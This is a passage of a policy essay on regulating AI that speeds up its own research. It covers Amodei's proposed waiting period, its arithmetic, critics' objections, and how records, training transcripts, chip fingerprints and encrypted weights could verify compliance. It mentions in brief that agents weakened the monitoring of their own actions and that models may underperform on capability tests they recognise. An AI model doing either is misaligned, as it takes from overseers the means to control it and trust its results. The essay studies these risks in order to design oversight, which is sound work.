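Both rules work only if a maker can describe its changes before making them. That is much harder for a frontier laboratory, where AI increasingly helps decide what the next model will be. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on what is treated as the system. The laboratory as a whole, including its staff and its models, uses each version to produce the next, although no single model rewrites itself.

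*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. Both companies were describing their own progress.

In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) judges that AI now does most of the experiment design, coding and grading of results, while humans supervise. Full recursive self-improvement would begin when AI designed, trained and tested its own successor without human involvement.

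METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei says AI can't yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a US law with five elements. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

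1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its safety practices operate as it describes. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors.
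4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend this period substantially.
5. **Pacing.** Above certain levels of capability, the company may not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth element restricts self-modification most directly. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used AI for routine improvements, such as speeding up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which could build the next, without any human understanding what changed. The waiting period is meant to separate these two cases.

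A plan like the FDA's could cover some routine changes. For example, a laboratory could let Claude rewrite chip code whenever the results stay identical and the code runs faster. But nobody can list in advance the research ideas of a model more capable than any before it. A general model also has no standard comparable to whether a heart image is usable, because nobody has specified safe behaviour exactly. The waiting period therefore restricts when the new model may do research, but not what changes it may suggest. It gives people time to run tests but doesn't test anything itself.

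Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those 14 days, it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### How much a waiting period slows research

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days because research continues with the old model's help. Suppose the next model would take 360 days to develop without AI. The old model doubles the pace of research, and the new one triples it.

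- Without a wait, the laboratory finishes in 360/3 = 120 days.
- With a 60-day wait, the old model's help gets 120 days' worth of work done by the end of the wait. The new model's help gets the remaining 240 done in 80 days, for a total of 140.

The wait costs 20 days. In general, if the old model multiplies the pace by *a* and the new one by *b*, a wait of *W* days costs

*W* × (1 − *a*/*b*) days,

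as long as the work isn't finished before the wait ends. In this example, a 90-day wait would cost 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would cost about 5.

The time lost rises with the difference between the models. If the new model made research ten times as fast instead of three times, the 60-day wait would set research back 48 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on small improvements and much more on a sudden leap, which is when people most need time to check the new model.

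### Objections that the plan is too weak

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

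These are medians with wide uncertainty. The forecast for the longer wait generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If the rule covered only major new models, a company could avoid it by making a series of small upgrades. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay alone puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably slightly too low.

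Lifland supports the waiting period, but thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower progress. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a domestic law wouldn't be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely.

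Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days, comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Even if six more generations of models came between rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

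In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also finds Anthropic's safety standards inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws. Both think following the rules shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm.

### Objections that it is too strong

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while startups can't, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

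Limiting the law to companies near the frontier answers the objection about small models. It doesn't fully answer the one about startups, because a new company would face the costs as soon as it came close to the leaders. The exemption also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

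Another objection is that a company that waits alone may lose its position to competitors, since Amodei acknowledges that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times suggests that this pressure explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. A law would remove the disadvantage among US companies, but not against Chinese ones. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

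A law would also need a way to catch companies that break it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the debate, Amodei concedes that Anthropic's safety reports leave the company "choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but they also need records they can trust.

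### What a laboratory would have to record

Suppose a law bans a laboratory from using a new model for capability research until 60 days after the model's training ends. An outsider would need at least five kinds of record to check compliance.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Start and end times, the chips used, and hashes of the code, data and every saved version of the weights | Which models exist and when each wait began |
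| Test results | Hashes of the model, its harness and the tests, the scores, and who ran the tests | Whether M is capable enough for the rule to apply |
| Model use | The version used, the time, the user or agent, the project and the request | Whether anyone used M for banned research |
| Code changes | The person or model version that wrote each change, and who reviewed it | Whether M wrote code for its successor |
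| Approvals | Who approved what, when, for which version, and any exceptions | Whether the approval came after the tests |

The laboratory would sign each entry, link it to the previous entry and regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. It could then keep the contents confidential, but couldn't later delete or alter an entry without detection.

Suppose M finishes training on March 1, so the wait ends on April 30. On March 20, somebody changes the training code for M's successor. The change record lists an engineer as the author and an older model as the assistant, which the rule allows. But the use record shows that the same engineer sent M a request an hour earlier, under a project called "security testing". An evaluator would have to read the request to find out whether M had suggested the change.

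The example shows why a record of code authors isn't enough. An engineer can ask M for an idea and then type it in themselves, or pass it to the older model. The record would correctly show who wrote the code, but not where the idea came from.

The purpose of a request can also be unclear. Anthropic reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that Anthropic's models found many of them. If M finds a bug that wastes a tenth of the computing power in a training run, fixing it may improve both security and the next model. The law would need a rule for such cases, and an embedded evaluator could ask the people involved what they were doing.

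A laboratory could also avoid the wait by training M a little each week and never declaring it finished, while using saved versions for research. To prevent this, the wait could start when any saved version first crosses a capability threshold, and apply to all later versions.

M can also influence its successor through data. If M writes a million worked solutions during a safety project, the laboratory might add them to the next model's training data. The training record would therefore have to identify which model wrote each dataset.

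The laboratory also can't leave record-keeping to the agents it supervises. Agents at OpenAI have already weakened the monitoring of their own actions, so agents must not be able to change the recorder or its settings. The capability tests need protection too, because models often recognise a test and could perform worse on it than in real use.

### Attesting a training run

A list of hashes shows that a laboratory had certain files at certain times, but not that the recorded training produced the recorded weights. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that laboratories keep a training transcript, a record detailed enough for an inspector to check how a model was trained.

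1. The laboratory saves the weights at regular intervals. It records a hash of each saved version, along with the code, the settings, the random seed and the order of the data.
2. After the laboratory has committed to these hashes, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
3. The inspector loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training on trusted chips.
4. The inspector compares the result with the weights the laboratory saved at the end of the interval.

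If a run has 1,000 intervals, repeating 20 of them takes about 2% as much computation as the original training. The chance of catching at least one falsified interval is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if the laboratory falsified 10% of them, but only 2% if it falsified one. Rounding can make a repeated interval differ slightly from the original even when the laboratory reported it honestly, so the inspector needs either a tolerance or the fixed conditions that bit-exact checking requires.

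The training data needs a separate check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that a model temporarily memorizes examples it has just seen. If the transcript lists a document in a given training interval, the weights saved soon afterwards should predict that document unusually well. If they don't, the laboratory may not have trained on it.

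These checks can reveal a false account of a declared run. They can't reveal a run that the laboratory never declared.

### Evidence from the chips

To find undeclared runs, Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the laboratory to match every fingerprint to a declared run. Governments would also have to track who owns large numbers of chips, since a laboratory could otherwise train a model on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

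Inspecting a random sample of chips would work well against large training runs. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a run. If each of those 10,000 recorded at least one fingerprint during the run, an inspector who checked 50 random chips would miss the run only about 0.5% of the time.

Chip-level evidence would work badly against brief use of a finished model. If M fits on eight chips, the laboratory could run it on 0.008% of its hardware, and a check of 50 chips would have only a 0.4% chance of including any of the eight. Comparing total computing time with the declared projects wouldn't help much either, because ordinary idle time could easily hide so small a share. Chip-level evidence therefore suits a limit on the size of training runs better than it suits a waiting period. This is relevant to Lifland's preference for capping the computing power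 that companies spend on AI research, although a cap that covered small experiments would also require inspectors to account for many small jobs.

The proposal would require changes to the chips or their firmware, because today's AI chips don't keep a record of weights for inspectors. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports a Chip Security bill in Congress. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, which could help governments track them but wouldn't show what they were computing.

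During the waiting period, a laboratory could control access to M's weights instead of accounting for every chip. It would encrypt the weights as soon as training ended and release the key only to servers that had attested to running approved software, as in the MITRE framework. That software would record every request and accept only those from safety and security projects until the wait ended. An outside evaluator could hold part of the key so the laboratory couldn't secretly start M on another server.

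This arrangement would fail if somebody kept an unencrypted copy of M from the training run, so the training servers would need the same protection. A person with permission to use M for security work could still ask it for a better training method. The server would log the request, but somebody would have to read it and decide whether it was security work or capability research.
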